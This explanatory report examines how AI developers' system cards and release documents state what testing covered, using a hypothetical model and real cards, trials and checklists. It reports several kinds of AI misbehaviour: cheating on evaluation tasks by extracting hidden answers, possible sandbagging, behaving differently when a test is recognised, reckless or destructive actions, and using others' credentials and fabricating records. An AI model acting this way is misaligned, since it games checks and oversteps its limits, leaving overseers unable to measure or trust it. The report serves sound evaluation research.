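# Communicating the Limits of AI Testing and the Risks That Remain: Transparency Reports, Release Documentation and Briefings

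## The documents, their readers and the terms they use

AI companies issue a set of documents with every major model they release, together called *release documentation*. The longest is usually the *system card*, in which the developer reports how it tested the model and what it did to make it safer. Some companies call it a model card or a model report. The set also includes release notes, documentation for programmers, answers to common questions and notices inside the product. Regulators in some places also receive material that the public does not. People build products, follow advice and open investigations based on these documents, so it matters what a company can truthfully claim in them. That depends on what its tests covered and how much risk remains after its precautions.

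### One release, followed through its documents

Suppose a company called Norvane is about to release a chat model named Lantern 2. Because people will ask it about their medicines, Norvane's staff write 1,000 questions about doses and drug interactions. They put each question to the model in a fresh conversation, in English and without web search. Pharmacists review the answers and judge 40 of them dangerous. Norvane then adds a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, and runs the same questions again. This time six dangerous answers get past the filter.

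Each run is a *test*, a procedure with stated conditions and a result. The filter is a *safeguard*, a measure that lowers risk. Norvane could also have used other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse some questions or restricting who may use it. The *testing boundary* separates the conditions under which Norvane tested Lantern (this version, English, single questions, no search) from those under which it did not. Lantern will launch in thirty languages with search switched on, so much of its use will fall outside the boundary from the first day.

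*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. The second run's figure of 6 in 1,000 is not a full measure of it, because the figure covers only the tested conditions and counts the six answers without weighing how badly each could hurt someone. The risk in a long conversation in Portuguese, which nobody has measured, may be higher or lower.

A *claim* is any statement about the model that a reader might act on, and Norvane makes several out of this one test. The system card gives both figures with their conditions. The release notes promise "safer answers about medicines", which many readers will take as a comparison with Lantern 1, which never went through the test. The FAQ says that pharmacists tested the model, and the notice under the chat box warns that Lantern can make mistakes. None of these claims is plainly false, but if the filter is off by default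 for programmers who connect their own software to the model, they get the version with 40 dangerous answers in 1,000 and can't learn this from the release notes. If the marketing page adds that Lantern is reliable on medicines in all thirty languages, that is an *untested claim*, a statement that no reported test bears on, whether or not it is true.

The confidential report to the regulator describes a test in which Norvane's staff tried to get Lantern to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. They found no sign that it could. This is a *null result*, an outcome that shows no failure or, in a comparison, no significant difference. How informative it is depends on *elicitation*, the effort the testers made to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. The test did not find the ability, but saying that Lantern lacks it would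 be a *rule-out claim*, which needs much more support.

Norvane's judgement also depends on a *condition of validity*, a circumstance that must hold for the judgement to stand. The condition here is that nobody outside the company can retrain the model. Norvane withholds the prompts from the public card because they might help an attacker. It shows them to a *third-party evaluator*, an organisation outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's tests. Norvane then publishes the evaluator's *attestation*, a statement confirming that it has seen the withheld material and describing what it found.

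In June 2026, Anthropic released one trained model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of vetted partners. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic commits to stating throughout which of the two it evaluated. Readers can then tell whether a result is evidence about what the underlying model can do (Mythos 5) or what an ordinary user will encounter (Fable 5).

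OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a different problem that August, when it put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but left the older version running in its coding tool, Codex, under the same name. OpenAI's card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the two by month of release, "July" and "August". Readers need to know the month before they can use a test result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From model cards to legal duties

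Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in a 2018 preprint, formally published in 2019. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes the original model card as a short document accompanying a trained model, with its intended use, its evaluation data and the ethical considerations that a responsible user would want to know.

A model does little on its own, however. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison with an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis and wheels. It credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises across the whole chain of data, model and product. Meta wrote its cards for general readers, and 22 of them explain systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI used the name for its GPT-4 system card in March 2023. Samadi regards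 that card as one of the founding documents of the present genre and notes OpenAI's candour in describing its own safeguards as limited and, in some cases, brittle.

The names for these documents are still not used consistently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has "System Card" on its title page and "model card" in its introduction. Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" on page 13 of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after publishing it. The label now matters little, but the older distinction between a model and a system is still useful because tests of a bare model and tests of a finished product measure different things.

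For some years, publication depended on companies' promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and the results of its risk assessments. The following spring, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not appeared (Fortune, 2025). When Google did publish the card, critics called it meagre. Fortune also reported that OpenAI was not issuing a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because, the company said, it was "not a frontier model", meaning not among the most capable models at the time.

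Legal duties began arriving in 2025, in the European Union and California. California requires a developer to publish a *transparency report* on a frontier model's uses, restrictions, risk assessments and results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to both sets of rules and to the compliance framework Anthropic wrote for them.

### How much companies write

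Anthropic's cards have quickly grown longer. The company published six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). The Claude 4 card of 2025 had 122 pages according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), and 124 according to Samadi. A personal note by kingjinsight gives 232 pages for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

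The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Anthropic corrected it on 25 June 2026, ends on page 317. The blogger thezvi gave 319 in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*; the difference may come from the corrections or from a different way of counting. The card for their successors, dated 1 September, ends on page 212, so newer cards are not always longer.

Other companies arrange their documents differently, so page counts are a poor way to compare them. OpenAI publishes its main cards as web pages. For its GPT-6 Astra model, it also published a short numbered summary of safety findings that points to the full card. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, puts the full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card of an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for the architecture and training data.

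Readers disagree about whether longer documents are better. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found OpenAI's shorter card "stingy" after some of Anthropic's "giant doorstops". Samadi warns that length can itself make a report opaque, and that a very comprehensive report may give readers confidence before they have understood its limits. These are the reactions of two people who read such documents closely, which most people who act on a release do not have time to do.

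### Four readers and their decisions

Whether a document helps its reader with the decision they face is a more useful measure than its length. The table lists four readers, with Lantern as the example. A *downstream developer* is a person or company that builds a product on another company's model.

| Reader | Must decide | Needs to know | In the Lantern case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream developer | Whether to build on the model, and with which safeguards of their own | Whether the test conditions match the planned product | Does the filter come with the model? |
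| User | Whether to rely on an answer | How often answers of this kind go wrong, and how to check one | Should I ask a pharmacist before taking this dose? |
| Regulator | Whether to intervene | How severe the residual risk is, and how good the evidence for it, including what the company withheld | How hard did Norvane try to elicit help with a pathogen? |
| Journalist | What to report | What is new, who checked it, and what nobody tested | Safer than what? |

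Corporate reporting has a detailed example of starting from the reader. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft the non-profit issued in July, covers what companies should tell investors and others about AI governance, strategy, risk management and metrics across the whole firm. It does not cover system cards, but its central principle also applies to them.

That principle is *materiality*, which Partnership on AI takes from existing reporting standards. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's primary users. Deciding what is material therefore requires first identifying those users. Partnership on AI adds that a company should leave out immaterial information even where a standard asks for it, since unnecessary detail can hide what matters.

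In an annex, Partnership on AI grades eight kinds of document by their use to six audiences. Model and system cards get the top grade for regulators, for business customers and developers, for insurers and for safety researchers, and the middle grade for investors and civil society. Ordinary users and journalists have no column. Partnership on AI offers the table as a general analysis, so it is informed judgement and not a measurement of who reads what. The omission seems about right all the same, since most users will meet the product notice long before they meet the card. (The annex also applies the name "transparency reports" to something else, namely reports on how companies handle user data and enforce content rules.)

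Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that one document, however good, could not serve all four readers. They say some readers care about the model, some about the system around it and some about the corporation, and that a benchmark score that helps a researcher or a customer is unlikely to mean much to a policymaker. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it, so they are defending their own approach. Still, the contents list of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card supports their argument. About 119 of the card's 317 pages concern *alignment* (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and 56 concern capabilities. Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and political bias, which a parent or an ordinary user might look for first, together take up 18 pages.

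At two minutes a page, the whole card takes over ten hours to read, which a journalist cannot do on launch day. If Anthropic cut it to a length that a journalist could manage, a safety researcher could no longer check the results. The regulator may also need prompts that Norvane has good reason to keep from everyone else, and editing would not make those prompts suitable for publication.

A single document has the advantage that everyone reads the same claims, whereas a company that writes five may word them differently in each. In their CLeAR framework for AI documentation, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues ask that documentation be legible and actionable for its intended audience, which favours separate versions. They also ask that it be comparable from one model to the next, which favours a fixed format. Samadi argues that a set of documents need not be weaker than one long report, provided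 readers have a stable route through the set. Problems arise when the short document circulates without the others.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a mild example. In the launch post's paragraph on alignment, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and referred readers to the system card. The card's executive summary makes much the same comparison, but adds on page 4 that the model sometimes still takes "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal workings indicates it is aware that these actions are transgressive. A downstream developer would want to know this before giving the model access to a company's files.

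## What a test result does and does not show

Norvane's staff tried and failed to get Lantern to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A report could describe that result in four ways. Each needs different evidence, but reports often switch between them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern can do X | A success that others can check, under stated conditions | The discovery that it was a fluke, or that the answer had leaked into the test |
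| We did not see Lantern do X | An accurate account of what the testers tried | Only an error in that account |
| Lantern cannot do X | Strong elicitation, without safeguards, and a result well short of what X requires | A better prompt, more attempts, a new tool, further training |
| Lantern will not do X in use | Evidence from conditions like those of use, including from people trying to make it fail | A new kind of user, a new attack, or a model that behaves differently in tests |

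One solid success shows that a model can do something, but failures, however many, don't show that it can't, since the next prompt might work. If failures are the only evidence, testers can report only that they did not see the model do it.

A model's ability can also differ from its behaviour. A model may be able to explain a synthesis but refuse every time, so the claims that it can explain the synthesis and that it will not do so in use may both be true of the same release. Anthropic's labelling of results as Mythos 5 or Fable 5 helps to keep these claims separate.

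OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a good example of a company treating a model's ability as uncertain. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that gpt-5-thinking, the slower and more deliberate of the two main GPT-5 models, could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did not take this as proof that the model couldn't, and as a precaution it applied the safeguards that its policy requires for models that can.

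### Why weak elicitation undermines "cannot"

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not bring it out fully, or that a safeguard suppressed it. Readers often cannot tell which, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. They also warn against reporting results only for a model with its safeguards on. Such results can understate how dangerous the model would be if someone got around the safeguards.

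Suppose Norvane's testers asked about the pathogen twenty times in plain English and Lantern refused each time. They learned something about when Lantern refuses, but almost nothing about what it knows. An attacker might try hundreds of wordings, split the task into harmless-looking parts or connect a search tool. If the model's files leaked, the attacker could train the refusals away. The claim "Lantern cannot do this" has to be true even when an attacker uses these methods, so the testers can support it only if they have tried at least as hard as a capable attacker would.

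Even a well-elicited score needs a point of comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe expert performance as a natural threshold, below which a developer might rule out a risk. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues compared its results with experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one of the six, a virology test, the experts took a harder version, so the comparison favours the model. These results would not have supported a claim that Gemini lacked expert-level knowledge. Reed and colleagues also examined reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none of the three companies fully described its elicitation.

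Elicitation takes time, and outside testers rarely get enough of it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before release but received four, so it narrowed its assessment. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more. A null result from a short test is still worth publishing if the report gives the test's length alongside it.

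Testers can also miss an ability because the model holds back. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either on a person's instructions or of its own accord. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. Anthropic raises it as a possibility, which developers have to address if they claim that a model "cannot" do something, but not if they say only "we did not see it".

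### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose Norvane runs 300 conversations of the kind its users will have and finds no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could be zero, or it could be too low to show up in 300 conversations. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible after this result.

Call the true failure rate *p*. One conversation passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent conversations all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, statisticians reject a value of *p* if it would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The upper limit is therefore the value at which

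(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This shortcut is called the rule of three.

| Conversations with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) | Failures that this allows in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950,000 |
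| 300 | 0.99% | about 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 10 |

Norvane's result of no failures in 300 conversations is compatible with up to 100,000 dangerous answers in 10 million conversations. That figure is an upper limit, and the real number may be far lower. The calculation also does not give a 95% probability that the rate is under 1%, since that would depend partly on what one had reason to believe before the test. Norvane can say that it saw no failures in 300 conversations and that this is consistent with a rate of up to about 1%.

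Even that limit holds only if the conversations are independent and resemble the ones people will really have, and the grader catches every failure. If Norvane's 300 conversations are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, they count as 30 trials and the limit rises to nearly 10%. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit roughly doubles.

Graders make mistakes, and for large tests they are often language models. When OpenAI compared its automatic grader of GPT-5's factual errors with human graders, the two agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and judged that the automatic grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. That is reassuring about the grader, but it also means that human review is an imperfect standard.

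The calculation does not apply to attackers, because they search for failures instead of sampling at random. However many random trials a model passes, they do not limit the failure rate an attacker can reach. An attacker who only repeats a request that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 tries. Most will do better, because they learn from each refusal, keep what works and share it. Once a prompt works reliably, the failure rate for everyone who uses it may be close to 100%, even if the average over ordinary conversations is low.

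For this reason developers test attacks separately. OpenAI inserted known *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, into harmful requests to gpt-5-thinking, which avoided unsafe output at least 99.5% of the time in every category. The figure applies only to the jailbreaks OpenAI tested, and people may invent more effective ones after release.

### When "no significant difference" hides an effect

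Other null results come from comparing two groups of people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

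The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was far from statistically significant, and a reporter could easily reduce the result to "AI gives novices no help with viruses".

Nine successes among 153 people are too few to support that headline. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

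Most of the other measures lean towards a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded against 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. They added this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. Even so, they estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

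A system card could cite this trial as evidence that mid-2025 models did not measurably raise completion among novices, though the best estimate was a modest benefit. It could not cite the trial as evidence of "no uplift", let alone for claims about later models. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis.

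The trial also counts against the opposite exaggeration, that if a model can answer test questions well, a novice using it can do the work. Models of that generation did well on written biology tests, yet they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, though it is easy to treat it as no difference. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, the faster of the main GPT-5 models, with the older GPT-4o on a set of realistic conversations, and the new model scored lower in several categories. OpenAI wrote that three of the declines were not statistically significant and "can be attributed to natural noise in the evaluation". Noise could explain them, but so could a real decline too small for the test to detect. One of the three categories was sexual content involving minors,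 where a reader would want to know how large a decline the test might have missed.

### Tests that stop telling models apart

Two models can also tie because the test is too easy to separate them. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models on the version it recommends, which requires them to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have missed what looks like a real gain in virology.

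Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have reached its limit, which is plausible but not certain. OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions and gave no confidence intervals for the virology scores, so chance may account for part of the tie. Scores are comparable only between models on the same form, so the drop from 59% to 44% between forms does not mean that o3 got worse.

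Researchers call a test *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum score that the test can hardly distinguish between them. OpenAI applied the word to its standard test for disallowed content, such as hateful material or illicit advice. The GPT-5 system card reported that OpenAI's recent models were close to perfect on this test, which "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". OpenAI planned to stop publishing the results and introduced a harder set of longer conversations. On the harder set, gpt-5-main did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice and significantly worse on threatening hate speech.

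A saturated test is still useful because a sudden fall in the score would show that something had broken. But it is poor evidence that a new model is safer than the last one, and scores near 100% may impress the readers who are least able to tell that the test was easy.

### One set of runs, three results

The scoring rule can sometimes change a test result more than any difference between models would. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that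 detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the values a robust measurement. The interval in the middle row is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Anything above 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

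The standard scoring method measures how much a model gets done within the rules. The most generous method measures whether the model reaches the goal by any means, and it overstates the model's skill if the model relied on a trick that works only in the test. A company could reasonably report either result, but it would mislead readers if it printed "11 hours" or "270 hours" without saying which scoring method it used.

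METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who sees the time horizon and the conclusion in the same summary could easily assume that the first supports the second. The cheating is a finding about how the model tends to behave, although the test was meant to measure its capabilities. That finding also depends on the test conditions, since METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats.

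### When the model recognises the test

A claim that a model will not do something in use depends on the model behaving in use as it did in the test. If the model can recognise the test, the result is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Running more tests of the same kind does not correct this error, because the error is not random, and the added tests only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

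Models now often recognise that they are being tested. In the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates "significant, and not always verbalized", meaning that the model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. According to a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5.2 reports such recognition in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A judge scores readings of the model's internal states from 1 to 10, and a transcript counts if it scores 6 or higher, which means the readings connect the recognition to a concrete choice the model made.

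Mythos 5.2's choice could have been for better or worse, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model put on good behaviour in 43% of its audits. cheema complains that the card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect. Without that information, a reader knows that the audit results may be off, but not whether to adjust them up or down.

The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task that tempts a model to take a shortcut. In some runs, peralice added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result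 holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises will make the model look more honest than it is.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether a model heeds warnings, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that the models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

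How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they recognized it as a test. When a model correctly identified the purpose as heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it interpreted the purpose as resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Merely mentioning a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised the success rate, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. They matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and they tested only six models.

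Because one model looked better under test and six looked worse, no standard correction, such as subtracting ten points from every safety score, would make the scores reliable. The results still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test beyond its specific setting. He also sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

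Evidence that a model "will not do X in use" is better when the model can't easily tell the test conditions from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a simulation in which models judged that they were being tested about as often as they do in real use. Misbehaviour is hard to forecast when its frequency changes by at least half from one model to the next. For misbehaviour of this kind, the simulation came closer to the true rate than the previous model's record did in 8 of 11 cases, and closer than a test with deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4. These results are encouraging, but they cover few cases. According to Infobae, OpenAI has since warned that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can show a model that it is in a simulation, even one built on real conversations.

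OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial audits, used alongside fixed tests and monitoring, in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. These audits have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records without telling the user. Such findings show that a model can do these things. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often the same failures occur in use.

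## How to state what was tested and what was not

Norvane's figure of six dangerous answers in 1,000 is hard to use unless readers know that the filter was on, the questions were in English and pharmacists did the grading. Norvane's staff could state this in a few lines. The fullest guide to what to include is STREAM, a checklist for tests of chemical and biological risk that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts.

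STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, what they compared the score with, and what they concluded. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for also giving the further details. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so normally at most 23 apply to a single test.

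STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself. A company that leaves out the experts' scores gets no credit for them, even if the test's inventors published them elsewhere. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company can earn full marks for a poor test if its report lets readers see that the test was poor. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

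### Seven entries for each test

Most of what STREAM asks for fits into seven entries, which can also be used for other kinds of risk. The table shows these entries for the second run of Norvane's medicines test.

| Entry | What to write | Lantern, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version, and how it differs from the released one | The released version |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and whether testers tried to get around them | Answer filter on; no attempts to get around it |
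| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, attempts, limits on time and computing | One attempt per question, fresh conversation, no search |
| Items and runs | How many, where they came from, who graded them | 1,000 questions by Norvane's staff, one run, graded by pharmacists |
| Uncertainty | The interval and its confidence level | 0.6% dangerous; 95% interval 0.2% to 1.3% |
| Human comparison | Who took the test and under what conditions, or why nobody did | None; no pharmacist answered the same questions |
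| What would have changed the conclusion | The result, and when the company settled on it | Norvane set none |

Companies often test several versions of a model in the weeks before release. STREAM accepts results from an earlier version if the report estimates how that version's abilities differ from the released model's. The models used for comparison change too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares against the latest versions of older models, and notes that their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. In its card for the August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI adds that graders, policies and datasets also change, so readers generally should not compare the card's scores directly with those in earlier cards.

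McCaslin and colleagues want results for the model both with and without its safeguards. Removing safeguards does not always raise the score. One OpenAI model did better on two tests with its safeguards on, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. If testers leave the safeguards on, the report should give the number of questions the model refused and the hours testers spent trying to get around the safeguards.

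An invented example in STREAM shows how much elicitation can change a score. A model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up and 52.6% with better supporting software. Adding more computing power and counting the best of five answers raises the score to 63.7%. Reporting only the first figure would be accurate but would understate the model by 16 points. OpenAI rightly warns in the GPT-5.4 card that its results are a lower bound, because longer runs or other set-ups might bring out more ability. Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried so that they can guess how far the true ability exceeds that bound.

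Reporting the number of test items matters most when a company leaves some out. According to the forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Leaving out 11 tasks can change the score by at most 2.2 percentage points, but that is enough to reverse a narrow lead over a competitor.

Readers also need to know where the test items came from. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card reports two tests that are biased in opposite directions, and discloses both biases. OpenAI built its main test of disallowed content around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. It took its tests of *prompt injection* (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) from the same data it had used for training, so the scores are weak evidence of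 how the model handles new attacks. Norvane has a milder version of the second problem, because it added its filter after seeing the first run and then reused the same questions. The filter may do worse on new ones.

For the human comparison, McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much they were paid, and what time and tools they had. Experts who are hurried or bored score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If a company has no human scores, it should explain why and offer another basis for comparison. Its own previous model is not enough by itself, because each release can look like a small step even as the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

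The seventh entry is the least familiar. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a developer states before the test that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level ability in the laboratory, and that a higher score would call for more testing. The developer registers this with an outside party, so it can't change the threshold after seeing the result. Reed and colleagues ask only for an indicative set of results that would have raised the company's estimate of the risk, and the company may revise that set later if it says so. A binding threshold would be open to the fair objection that companies weigh all the evidence together and can't reduce their judgement to a formula.

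### How current reports compare

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion.

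The figure of 16 combines the best entries from all three reports, and no single test came close to it. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19, again counting criteria met at least partly. All three companies used some version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals for it but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse.

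These grades involve judgement. Two analysts graded most tests separately, settled their differences in a meeting and invited objections from the companies, but all three analysts also helped create STREAM. The Future of Life Institute, in its own comparison of developers' tests, credits the Gemini card with human and expert baselines, which Reed and colleagues found missing. Perhaps the two groups counted different things. STREAM also did not exist when the companies wrote these reports. Reed and colleagues chose the reports partly for their detail, so most others of the time would probably have done worse.

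Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for 2026, though Reed and colleagues recommended one. OpenAI's recent cards suggest uneven progress. For a test of health conversations, the GPT-5.4 card gives the number of conversations (5,000), the scores of the old and new models (63.3% and 62.6%) and the average length of their answers. It gives no confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether the small fall is noise. For a test of bias, OpenAI names the model that did the grading and says its ratings were consistent with people's, but doesn't say how closely they agreed. In the August card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI defines "comparably" as "no statistically significant difference", so readers know it is a weaker claim than equal performance.

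The GPT-5.4 card also comes close to the seventh entry. OpenAI used the new model to replay recent conversations and estimate how often it would break the rules in actual use. OpenAI says it would have investigated further if it had seen "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories. That condition could have changed the conclusion, but it has no number, so only OpenAI can decide whether the results met it.

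Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, studied reporting on a much larger scale, using software that gathers published results into a common format. By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompting setting, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. These figures suggest that outsiders can rarely repeat or cross-check a published score. They can't be used to grade system cards, because many of the benchmarks test general skills such as mathematics, and the software may have missed details that companies published elsewhere.

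Evaluation Cards also let a reader trace a headline score to its source. For example, someone checking the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH would find the published collection of results it came from, then see that the evaluation used a 500-problem version of the test, a subset called advanced maths and accuracy as the measure. STREAM asks a company to describe such choices, whereas Evaluation Cards attach them to the score. A reader can choose between a research view and a policy view of the same record.

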